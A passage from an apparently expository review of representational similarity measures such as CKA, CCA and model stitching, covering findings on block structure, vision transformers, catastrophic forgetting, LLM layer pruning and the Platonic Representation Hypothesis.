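Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show that CCA and CKA measure how well the best linear readouts from two layers agree, averaged over many possible tasks. This explains why a geometric score should relate to function.

Let z be a column of target values, one per input. A ridge readout predicts z from the layer X with weights w that minimise ‖Xw − z‖² + κ‖w‖², where κ penalises large weights. Its predictions are

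H_X z, where H_X = X(XᵀX + κI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

We do the same for Y and draw the entries of z independently with mean 0 and variance 1. The average inner product between the two sets of predictions is then tr(H_X H_Y). Dividing by √(tr(H_X²) · tr(H_Y²)) gives a score that equals 1 when the readouts always agree.

H_X reweights the components of X as canonical ridge does, so the score is again CCA at κ = 0 and approaches linear CKA as κ grows. At κ = 0, readouts can use small components as easily as large ones, and increasing κ penalizes them more for using small components. Choosing between CCA and CKA therefore means choosing how heavily to penalize readouts for amplifying weak signals.

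Harvey and colleagues also prove that Procrustes distance puts an upper limit on the average distance between readouts, so if the Procrustes distance is small, the readouts must be similar on average. The converse holds for layers with a low participation ratio, meaning that most of their variance is in a few components.

This theory helps explain the results of Bo and colleagues, who defined behaviour through linear readouts. CKA and Procrustes measure that kind of behaviour almost directly. If a network uses its layers in some other way, for instance through a few specific neurons, the scores could agree less with its behaviour.

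An average over random targets also guarantees little about any particular target. Layers X and Y from the CKA examples get a nearly perfect score, although a readout can distinguish day from night using X but not Y. Most random targets involve many directions at once, so this failure barely affects the average.

### Where function and representation come apart

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not All Solutions Are Created Equal*, analysed how much a network's representation can vary while its function stays the same. They studied linear networks with one hidden layer, where they could work out the solutions exactly. They found that two networks can be similar in function but not in representation, or the reverse.

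CKA doesn't always track what networks do, because a network's output can ignore some of its hidden neurons. Suppose two networks both output u₁. One has the hidden layer [u₁, 10u₂], the other has [u₁, 10u₃], and both give the second neuron a weight of 0. Their outputs are identical, but the CKA between their hidden layers is 0.0001. Conversely, two networks with the same hidden layer [u₁, u₂] have a CKA of 1, but if one outputs only the first neuron and the other only the second, their outputs are uncorrelated.

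Braun and colleagues asked which requirements would tie the representation to the task. Robustness to noise in the weights does, but good generalisation and robustness to noise in the inputs do not, because they depend only on the function from inputs to outputs, which is the same for both networks in the first case. If small random errors of variance σ² disturb the output weights, the expected squared error in the output is σ² times the sum of the squared activations. This is 101σ² for [u₁, 10u₂], compared with σ² for a layer that contains only u₁. A network that has to tolerate such errors must therefore keep irrelevant activations small.

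A high similarity score between trained networks may therefore reflect pressures beyond the task. How strongly ordinary training exerts these pressures is an empirical question. Davari and colleagues changed CKA scores drastically with little loss of accuracy, but only by training networks for that purpose.

Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Updates*, proves a related limit for predicting how a network will change with further training. For one example, the gradient of the final layer's weights is the product of the activation vector a and the error vector e, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer. The inner product of the gradients for two examples is therefore

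(a · a′)(e · e′).

The first factor depends on the representation and the second on the labels. Suppose one task uses the labels "cat" and "dog", another uses "lorry" and "bus", and each task's predictions are restricted to its own labels. An error in the first task could be (0.3, −0.3, 0, 0), and one in the second (0, 0, 0.4, −0.4). Such errors always have an inner product of 0, so the updates are perpendicular even if the two tasks have identical activations. In that case, any score computed from the activations alone is the same as for a task compared with itself, so no formula can convert CKA into the similarity of the updates.

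The theorem covers only the final layer and requires tasks with the same list of outputs. It also concerns different tasks, whereas most comparisons in interpretability research involve networks with the same task. On pairs of tasks from the same image dataset, CKA's rank correlation with the similarity of final-layer updates was 0.45, and Sweeney does not claim that CKA is always uninformative about updates.

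Sweeney tested whether similarity scores could be used to choose the best task to train the language model Llama-3.1-8B on before moving to a target task. Sweeney kept the prompts fixed and changed only the word that stood for each answer, so the activations were identical. Choosing by activation-based scores was right 20% of the time, no better than guessing, while choosing by a score that included the errors was right 66.7% of the time. On 100 ordinary text domains, activation-based scores were competitive.

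### Model stitching

Model stitching tests directly whether one network can use another's representation. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced it in 2015. If R_A is the part of network A up to some layer, and T_B is the part of network B after the corresponding layer, the stitched network computes

F(x) = T_B(S(R_A(x))),

where S is a small stitching layer, usually an affine transformation. In convolutional networks, S mixes the filters in the same way at every position of the image. Researchers keep both networks fixed and train only S. They then compare the accuracy of F with that of B.

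In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) found that good networks of the same architecture could be stitched together with little loss in performance, even when one was trained with labels and the other without. They also found that the early layers of a network trained on more data, or for longer, could improve a weaker network when stitched into it. A symmetric score such as CKA can show that the two networks' layers differ, but not which are more useful.

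Csiszárik and colleagues found the same compatibility in networks that differed only in their starting weights. On CIFAR-10, stitched ResNet-20 networks nearly matched the original accuracy at most layers and reached 80% of it in the worst case. The researchers first fitted S by least squares, to bring A's transformed activations as close as possible to B's, and then trained it further on the task. This training lowered the variance explained by the fit, as it had to, because least squares had already maximized it. CKA between the transformed activations and B's own also fell, yet the stitched network improved, so activations can work better in B while becoming less similar to B's.

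*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) connects the two approaches by using kernel alignment, the quantity that CKA normalises and centres, to bound a stitched network's error. The bound can guarantee that stitching works when alignment is high, but it doesn't show that stitching will fail when alignment is low.

### Can dissimilar networks be stitched?

Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found in *Model Stitching* that small ResNets could be stitched accurately even between layers at very different depths, as long as the first network's layer came later than the second's. They suspected that the stitching layer produces activations that differ from those the second network normally receives but happen to give similar results.

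Balogh and Jelasity tested this on ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. They measured how often each method rated a layer as most similar to itself and how often it identified the corresponding layer in another network. "Direct" stitching fits S by least squares without training it on the task.

| Method | Itself, ResNet | Itself, transformer | Other network, ResNet | Other network, transformer |
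|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Procrustes | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Task-trained stitching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct stitching, accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct stitching, size of mismatch | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |

Under task-trained stitching, a layer often scored as a better match for another layer than for itself. This is a serious failure for a similarity measure, but it is less surprising if stitching is treated as a test of usefulness, since a later layer may have separated the classes better. Balogh and Jelasity argue that training on the task pushes the activations outside the range that the receiving network normally produces. They recommend direct stitching as a compromise between geometry and function. Direct stitching did not solve the problem for transformers,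 where every method performed poorly at finding the corresponding layer in another network.

The low Procrustes scores seem to conflict with the method's good results elsewhere. This may be because the formula Balogh and Jelasity give does not scale the layers to the same size. Missing scaling also explains why HSIC did much worse than CKA in the original layer-matching test.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) raise a more fundamental objection in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They successfully stitched together networks with very different biases, and networks trained on different tasks and kinds of data. They could even stitch clustered random noise into image classifiers in place of the first network's activations.

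The result for noise is easier to understand if each cluster stands for one class. An affine layer can send ten cluster centres to any ten points, as long as no centre is a weighted average of the others, so it can send each centre to a point that the receiving network labels correctly. The stitched network then classifies well, even though the noise contains nothing about the images except their class. Successful stitching may therefore show only that the first representation separates the classes in a way an affine layer can use.

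According to *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, the problem arises because standard stitching does not account for which input changes each network is insensitive to. Suppose one network recognises cats by their fur and another by their outline. Both separate cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, so stitching them may work well. If we change the fur and keep the outline, only the first network should change its answer. Ordinary test images cannot reveal this difference when fur and outline always indicate the same class.

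## What have layer comparisons shown about architecture and training?

Most findings that rest on similarity scores come from comparing the layers of one network with each other, or the same layer before and after further training. The best-supported findings also passed a test that does not use the score, such as deleting the compared layers.

### How to read a heat map

Researchers usually present these comparisons as a heat map, a grid whose rows and columns list layers from input to output. The colour of each cell shows how similar two layers are. When both axes list the layers of the same network, a CKA map is symmetric about its diagonal, and every cell on the diagonal is 1 because it compares a layer with itself. Neither is generally true when the axes list the layers of different networks.

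The table is a small numerical heat map of linear CKA between the layers of a made-up network that learns to tell animals from vehicles. As in the earlier CKA examples, u₁ separates animals from vehicles, u₂ day from night, and u₃ close-ups from distant shots. The five layers are [u₁, u₂, u₃], [u₁, 3u₂, 10u₃], [2u₁, 2u₂, 10u₃], [3u₁, 10u₃] and [u₁].

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
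| 1 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 1 |

On a coloured map, layers 2 to 4 would appear as a bright square. If similarity fell steadily with the distance between layers, the map would have a bright band along the diagonal instead.

Some patterns come from the architecture. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in a 62-layer residual network. Activations recorded just after a block added its output to its input resembled each other, but activations recorded inside the blocks did not. Many heat maps include both kinds of activation, so they have more rows than the network's stated depth.

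### Depth and width in early image networks

The first findings, from 2019 to 2022, concern image networks far smaller than current models, but researchers still use the methods behind them.

Kornblith and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, along with versions that repeated its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth improved accuracy, but larger multiples reduced it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one, as measured by CKA. To check whether these layers did anything useful, the researchers trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations. The classifiers became more accurate from layer to layer in the shallower networks, but in the deepest one their accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through. This result does not depend on CKA, so it is independent evidence that the later layers did not make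 the classes easier to separate.

The researchers also compared networks of different widths. Wider networks were more similar to each other, and early layers approached a CKA of 1 at smaller widths than later layers did. Morcos and colleagues had already found greater similarity among wider networks using PWCCA. Their result is independent support from a second similarity measure, but it does not test what the networks can do.

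In a third comparison, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones. Both were much less similar to untrained networks, so the images and the architecture alone do not explain the similarity.

### Block structure and its explanation

In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020), Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith drew heat maps of layer similarity for residual networks of many sizes. In the deepest and widest ones, a large bright square, which they called the block structure, covered many of the later layers. It also appeared in networks without residual connections. Narrower networks showed it too when they had less training data, so it depends on a network's size relative to its data.

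They traced the square to a single principal component, which explained most of the variance in the block's layers and stayed nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing it almost eliminated the square. The same is true of the made-up network, where removing u₃ lowers the CKA between layers 2 and 4 from 0.99 to 0.11.

Two further tests suggested that these layers were redundant. Classifiers trained on successive layers improved little inside the block structure. Deleting residual blocks one at a time from the middle of the network, while keeping the connections that bypass them, had little effect on accuracy, but the same deletions lowered accuracy more in networks without the block structure. Nguyen and colleagues suggested using layer similarity to compress networks.

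Layers outside the block were fairly similar across networks with different starting weights, but layers inside it were highly dissimilar. This did not fit well with the idea that the shared component captured something important about the data.

The same researchers, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, explained this two years later in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022). They measured how strongly each test image activated the dominant component. Most images had small values, but a few had values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another network of the same design. Leaving out the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block structure in all three networks tested, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

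A few images can have this effect because a small group of inputs far from the rest can create a component that outweighs all the others, as in the experiments by Davari and colleagues. CKA between two such layers then mainly measures whether the same images are far from the rest in both.

To test the role of colour, Nguyen and colleagues replaced each image with a solid block of the colour in its top-left corner. The network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded even more strongly to solid blue, but not to solid white. The other network did the reverse. Randomly changing the colours of training images reduced the block structure.

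They also trained networks with a penalty that applied whenever the first component explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the block structure without reducing accuracy, and slightly improved accuracy on CIFAR-100. The penalty may have had other effects, so the improvement does not show that the block structure was harmful.

The high similarity scores in the block structure mostly reflect how the layers represent a few images, so they do not show that the layers represent images in general similarly. They also do not explain the 2020 deletion result, which remains valid because it measured accuracy directly.

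The heat maps also hid changes during training. In a run of 300 passes through the data, the map looked much the same from about the 20th pass onwards, but the representations inside the block, and the images that dominated them, kept changing until much later. Each heat map compares the network's layers only with each other at one moment in training, so maps from different moments can look the same even when all the layers have changed together.

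### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and processes them with attention, which lets any patch draw on any other. The early layers of a convolutional network combine only nearby parts of the image. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) compared the two designs in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, mostly using networks trained on JFT-300M, a very large image collection.

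The transformers had nearly uniform heat maps, with high similarity even between early and late layers, while the heat maps of the convolutional residual networks showed distinct stages. In direct comparisons, the lower half of a residual network resembled only about the lowest quarter of a transformer. The last third of the transformer was less similar to all the residual network's layers.

Raghu and colleagues looked for a reason in the attention heads, which perform attention in parallel within each layer. They measured the average distance between a patch and the patches each head drew on. Even the lowest layers had some heads that covered most of the image. Groups of heads that drew on more distant patches had activations less similar to those of the early convolutional layers. This comparison still uses CKA, but it links the score to a measurable difference in what the layers compute.

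Researchers have more direct evidence for what causes the uniform heat map. Like residual networks, transformers have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Raghu and colleagues trained new transformers without the skip connections in one block. The layers before that block no longer resembled the layers after it, so the skip connections were responsible for much of the uniformity. Removing them from a middle block also reduced performance by 4%.

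A skip connection can keep similarity high even when a layer adds new information, so this experiment does not show that early and late layers contain the same information. Suppose a layer's input is [2u₁, 0] and the layer adds [0, u₂]. The CKA between the input and the result, [2u₁, u₂], is 0.97, but only the result distinguishes day from night.

Raghu and colleagues also used CKA to test whether late layers keep track of position. In transformers, the activations for an interior patch were most similar to the corresponding part of the original image. This match was much weaker in residual networks. Classifiers did poorly at naming the object in an image from one late patch of a standard transformer, as we would expect if each patch mainly represents its own location. In a transformer trained to classify by averaging all its patches, classifiers did well from single patches, and the match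 between patches and image locations was weaker.

*Teaching Matters*, a 2023 follow-up, compared several training methods and found some similarity between models trained to reconstruct images and models trained by contrasting them. It notes that earlier studies of this kind had largely examined transformers trained with labels. The difference between architectures in the 2021 study is therefore best established for networks trained that way.

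### Which layers change when a network forgets

A network that learns a second task often gets much worse at the first, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020), in *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, used CKA to find where the network changes. They trained image networks on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task, and compared every stage of the network before and after the second task. The lower layers stayed similar and the higher layers changed considerably. The same pattern appeared in three architectures and in a second experiment, where the categories stayed the same but the kinds of images in them changed.

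A low CKA score shows where a network changed, but not whether that change causes forgetting, so Ramasesh and colleagues ran two interventions. First, they froze the lowest layers during training on the second task, and the network learned it almost as well. Then they reset some layers of networks trained on both tasks to their earlier weights. Resetting the highest layers restored much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while resetting the same number of the lowest layers helped less. The resets are the study's best evidence about what causes forgetting, because they reversed the change and measured the effect.

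Two common ways to reduce forgetting are to penalise changes to the weights and to mix examples from the first task into training on the second. Both also kept the higher layers more similar to how they were before the second task. But Ramasesh and colleagues describe a third method, weight orthogonalisation, that can prevent forgetting even when the higher layers change by an arbitrary amount.

A simplified model explains how this can happen. Suppose only the last layer's weights change during the second task. One training step then changes the output for an old input x by

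Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) · ∂L/∂f(x′),

where η is the step size, the sum runs over the new training inputs x′, and L is the training loss. Θ(x, x′) is the inner product of the two inputs' activation vectors, as in an uncentred Gram matrix. If the old and new inputs have perpendicular activation vectors, the old outputs do not change. If the two tasks are identical, the outputs may change, but the network is only practising what it already knows. Forgetting should therefore be worst for tasks of intermediate similarity, and the experiments agreed with this prediction.

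### What CKA added to the study of reinforcement learning

In a 2025 study of forgetting in language models, Shenfeld and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed a model's representations much less than supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) did. They measured the change using nearest-neighbour scores on unrelated Wikipedia text. They included this comparison because scores on old benchmarks can fall for superficial reasons, such as a change in answer format, whereas a drop in similarity on unrelated text suggests a deeper change.

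Their main argument rests on outputs instead. For each prompt in the new task, they compared the original model's probabilities π₀ with the trained model's probabilities π using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ π₀(y) log(π₀(y)/π(y)),

where the sum runs over possible answers y. It is 0 when the two models give the same probabilities. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

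They studied the relation more closely in a small network that classified digits as even or odd. Any digit of the right parity counted as correct, so many different sets of output probabilities solved the task. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on pictures of clothing, which the network had learned to classify earlier. The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while two measures of how far activations had moved explained 52% and 55%. These two measures were plain distances, so the result does not directly test CKA.

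Shenfeld and colleagues then calculated which correct answers would require the smallest KL divergence, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. This result supports the explanation based on outputs and means that supervised training does not have to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning. The similarity scores are consistent with that explanation but do not show how forgetting happens. Shenfeld and colleagues say they still cannot explain the mechanism, and list interference between representations as one possibility.

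### Similar layers in language models

Heat maps of language models also contain blocks. *Sliding-Window Merging for Compacting Patch-Redundant Layers in LLMs* (2025) found them in the middle layers of LLaMA2-7B, Vicuna-7B and LLaMA3-8B, while the first two layers and the last one were less similar to the rest. *Beyond Adjacent Layers* (2026) found three phases in models from several families: a short early phase, a large middle block and a late output phase. Nguyen and colleagues studied large networks trained on small image collections and said that language models needed separate investigation, so the blocks in language models may have a different cause.

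*Beyond Adjacent Layers* also counted pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in 13 models. It found between 3.6 and 15.9 non-adjacent pairs for every adjacent one. The paper interprets this as widespread redundancy between distant layers, but any long block of similar layers produces such a ratio. A block of m layers contains m − 1 adjacent pairs and (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 non-adjacent ones, so the ratio is (m − 2)/2, which is 15.9 for a single block of about 34 layers. The ratio therefore mainly reflects block length and does not show that one layer can replace another.

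Removing layers makes a model cheaper to run, and a common approach is to remove those whose output is similar to their input. Many methods measure this similarity as the cosine of the angle between a token's activation vectors before and after the layer. The vectors don't need to be aligned first because skip connections give them the same axes. Unlike CKA, cosine similarity is sensitive to rotation, which would usually affect the next layer too.

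*Beyond Adjacent Layers* reduced Qwen2.5-7B from 28 layers to 14 by grouping similar layers. Grouping by cosine similarity worked better than grouping by CKA, with a score of 35.01 compared with 48.92 (lower is better). The paper suggests this is because CKA averages away differences between individual inputs. The comparison covers only one model and one level of compression.

Recent methods add other information to the similarity between neighbouring layers:

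- *SimDiff* (2026) also measures how much each layer changes its input, including rare but large corrections. It reports keeping over 91% of LLaMA2-7B's performance after removing 25% of the layers.
- *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026) uses the whole table of layer similarities, because similarity extends further across depth in some architectures than in others.
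- *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) uses CKA to choose candidate layers in models that control robots. It then removes them and trains the model further to see whether it still works, on the grounds that high similarity alone does not guarantee this.

A model that still works after losing similar layers might also have worked after losing others. *Understanding Pruning Regimes in Vision-Language Models Through Domain-Aware Layer Selection* (2026) notes that removing layers at random can be surprisingly competitive in large models, and treats random removal as a necessary baseline. Without that baseline, a successful removal shows that the model did not need all its layers, but not that the similarity score helped to find the unneeded ones.

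### When similarity survives but performance does not

*Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removed half the layers from Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions collapsed, but the remaining layers had high CKA scores with layers of the original model. On one set of science questions, the last layer of the shortened Llama3-8B was most similar to layer 24 of the original, which suggests that much of the later processing had survived.

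This comparison used activations averaged over the text. When Shi and colleagues instead used only the token from which the model chooses its answer, the last layer was most similar to layer 9 of the original. CKA therefore detected the damage only when applied to the activations that mattered for the task. Averaging over tokens can hide a failure at a single important token.

Applying each model's final output weights to the activations of every layer showed where the answer formed. In the original models, the correct option's score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong option was negative in early layers and abruptly became positive around layer 18 in Llama3-8B, 19 in Llama2-7B and 30 in Qwen3-4B. Removing layers after this point did little harm. When earlier layers were also removed, the difference never became positive and accuracy collapsed. Further training did not repair Llama3-8B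 once it had lost 40.6% of its layers.

The layer removals are good evidence that the earlier layers are necessary. It is less certain that the model has not identified the answer before the transition, because those layers may already encode it in a form that the final output weights cannot decode. Shi and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.96 between the depth of the transition and the share of layers a model can lose. But the data come from several tasks on only three models, so they provide little independent evidence about how the relation varies between models.

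## Do separately trained networks arrive at the same representations?

The claim that separately trained networks arrive at similar representations has a weak and a strong form. The weak form covers networks that have the same architecture but start from different random weights. The strong form extends the claim to networks with different architectures, training data and even modalities (kinds of input, such as images and text).

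The weak form has mixed support. Csiszárik and colleagues could stitch separately trained networks together with little loss of accuracy, but Li and colleagues found many neurons in one network with no counterpart in another. Other studies fall between the two forms. According to a survey by Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, networks trained with and without labels have very similar middle layers but different final ones. Networks trained without labels on the same objective also tend to be similar, even with different architectures.

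### When do identical networks agree?

In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained pairs of identical networks on separate samples from the same source. They measured how well an input's nearest neighbour in one network predicts which inputs are close to it in the other.

In the simplest case, the networks learn to predict y = w·x + ε, where x is an input with d entries, w is a fixed list of true weights and ε is random noise. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the entries of w divided by the variance of the noise. The networks are linear, with one hidden layer and small starting weights. Each network's hidden layer then learns a single direction, which is w plus an error. Along each principal direction of the training inputs, the variance of this error is proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures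 how much the inputs vary in that direction. If α = n/d is the number of training samples per input entry, averaging over directions gives the correlation between the two learned directions:

ρ = SNR / (SNR + 1/(α − 1)) for α > 1,

ρ = α · SNR / (SNR + 1/(1 − α)) for α < 1.

The alignment score is −½ log(1 − ρ²) − ½ρ², which increases with ρ. The table gives ρ for two noise levels.

| Samples per input entry (α) | ρ at SNR 1 | ρ at SNR 5 |
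|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

More data doesn't always make networks more similar. At α = 1, a network has just enough freedom to fit every noisy training value exactly. Some directions then have a λ close to zero, which greatly magnifies the noise. The noise differs between the two samples, so the networks have almost nothing in common. With more samples, the noise averages out.

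Simulations matched the formula for linear networks. In networks with ReLU, alignment dipped similarly when the number of samples was close to the number of weights, but it did not fall to zero. The dip also appeared in convolutional networks trained on non-overlapping sets of CIFAR-10 images. In that experiment, Umar and Laio added noise by replacing some labels at random, and networks trained with fewer wrong labels were more alike. Both networks in each pair had the same starting weights, so this experiment shows the effect of different data but not of different random starts.

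Networks with more similar representations were not always more accurate. With very few samples, linear networks trained on cleaner data were more similar but had larger errors on new inputs. By contrast, Morcos and colleagues had found that wider networks, and networks trained on correct instead of shuffled labels, were both more similar and more accurate on test data.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the random starting weights can also have a lasting effect. They analyse a linear network that compresses its input x with a matrix E and reconstructs it as WEx. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible V, gives the same output. If training proceeds in infinitely small steps, EEᵀ − WᵀW stays at its random starting value. This value determines how stretched the final representation is, so CKA between two runs stays below 1 however much data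 they have. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, removes the difference between runs on the same data, and very small starting weights nearly remove it. Several of the theorem's predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet its assumptions, so it is unclear how much this mechanism matters in practice.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In the best-known version of the strong claim, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and modalities, and with different objectives, are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, with images and texts as different shadows of the same world.

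Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect separately trained networks to converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, a tendency they expect to be stronger in larger networks.

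They also prove convergence in an idealised world. The world is a series of discrete events, and each modality records every event with its own unique code. A contrastive network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. Under mild conditions, the best representation f satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that observations a and b occur together. The logarithm is their pointwise mutual information. Suppose boats and harbours each make up 10% of observations, and 4% of nearby pairs consist of a boat and a harbour. Chance alone would give 1%, so the inner product is log 4, or about 1.4, plus the constant. If every photograph has exactly one caption and every caption one photograph, the captions occur together with the same probabilities. A network trained on captions therefore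 learns the same inner products as one trained on photographs.

Real images and texts do not correspond one to one. A photograph has many possible captions, and a belief in freedom of speech is easy to put into words but hard to photograph. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that networks cannot fully converge if their inputs contain different information. However, in one real example that fits the theory, they arranged colours by how often they occur together in images and got roughly the same layout that language models learn from text. Both layouts resemble human colour perception.

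The main evidence in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" comes from nearest-neighbour overlap. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more tasks in a standard benchmark were more similar to each other. To compare vision models with language models, the researchers ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through a vision model and their captions through a language model, then checked how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both. Language models that predicted text better shared more neighbours with vision models, and the relation was roughly linear. More detailed captions also increased the overlap.

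But the scores reached only 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, which means the models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. This is well above the chance level of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

### How network size inflates the scores

More capable models are usually wider and deeper, and both width and depth can raise similarity scores even when the representations are no more similar. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) repeated the comparison on 1,024 image–caption pairs and corrected for both effects.

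When the number of inputs is fixed, wider layers have a higher CKA by chance. In this comparison, the ratio of layer width to number of inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8. Two unrelated random layers would have a CKA of about 0.16 at the lowest ratio and 0.89 at the highest, though the effect is smaller in real layers because their neurons are correlated. Width does not affect the chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap.

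Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. That score is likely to be higher by chance for deeper models, because there are more pairs to compare. Two models with 12 layers each give 144 layer pairs, and two with 60 layers give 3,600.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation baseline that includes the search for the best pair:

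1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same order for all its layers. Recompute every score and again keep the highest.
3. Repeat the shuffling many times, and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the highest scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ.

They applied this method to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The table shows how strongly similarity to vision models correlated with the language models' performance ranking, before and after calibration.

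| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, which depends on the distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. A comparison of video and language models found a similar result, but only the two largest video models showed a clear upward trend in nearest-neighbour overlap.

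Gröger and colleagues say the trend in global measures has largely disappeared, but a correlation of 0.45 is still a trend, though a weaker one. The original hypothesis also never relied much on CKA. Huh and colleagues had themselves found only a very weak trend with it, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*.

Shi and colleagues argue that the calibration can remove a real trend. The threshold τ tends to depend on the layer pair with the highest chance level, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose the best score rises from 0.50 for a small model to 0.60 for a large one, while τ rises from 0.20 to 0.45 because the large model has one layer with an unusually high chance level. The calibrated score then falls from 0.38 to 0.27. If the threshold for the large model's best pair alone were 0.20, using it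 would instead make the calibrated score rise from 0.38 to 0.50.

They found such a reversal in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, where calibration changed the CKA trend from 0.68 to −0.85. Calibration did not reverse the trend with model size when they fixed the layer in advance, at middle depth or at the end, and prepared the activations as Huh and colleagues had. It is therefore still unclear whether global similarity increases with size. Debiased CKA at layers fixed in advance would be a better test, because its chance level is zero for every pair.

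### Why neighbours can match when distances do not

Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on the order of distances from each input, while CKA also depends on their size. Applying any increasing function to all the distances in a layer leaves every neighbour list unchanged but can lower CKA considerably.

Shi and colleagues prove that changing the training objective can change the relative distances between inputs while preserving their order. In their idealised model, two networks learn the same relations among inputs with different contrastive objectives. If the first network places two inputs at squared distance D, the second approaches 2(1 − exp(−D/(2t))), where t is a constant called the temperature. With t = 0.1, squared distances of 0.1, 0.5 and 2 in the first network become 0.79, 1.84 and 2.00 in the second, so the largest is 2.5 times the smallest instead of 20 times. More training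 data makes the networks agree on neighbours but does not bring CKA to 1.

Bangachev and colleagues offer another explanation. They assume that each input has a few attributes, such as "red" or "vehicle", from a long list, and that a model represents the input as a weighted sum of directions, one for each attribute, plus noise. If the noise is small and the directions are nearly perpendicular, inputs that share many attributes have a large inner product in every model. Models can therefore give an input the same close neighbours even if they weight the attributes differently and so differ in other distances. This explanation assumes that all models use the same attributes, so it is not evidence that they do.

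### Do neighbours match in finer detail?

In a dataset of 1,024 inputs, an input's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of the dataset and may not be very similar to it. A photograph of a car may have other vehicles as its neighbours because the dataset contains no similar car. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for neighbours in much larger collections, comparing the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

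| Neighbours compared | 1,024 pairs | 15 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

An overlap of 0.008 is still about 12,000 times the chance level for 15 million pairs, so the image and text models have something in common. But identical representations would overlap completely at any collection size. Models of the same modality kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections, so the measure alone does not explain the near-total drop between image and text models.

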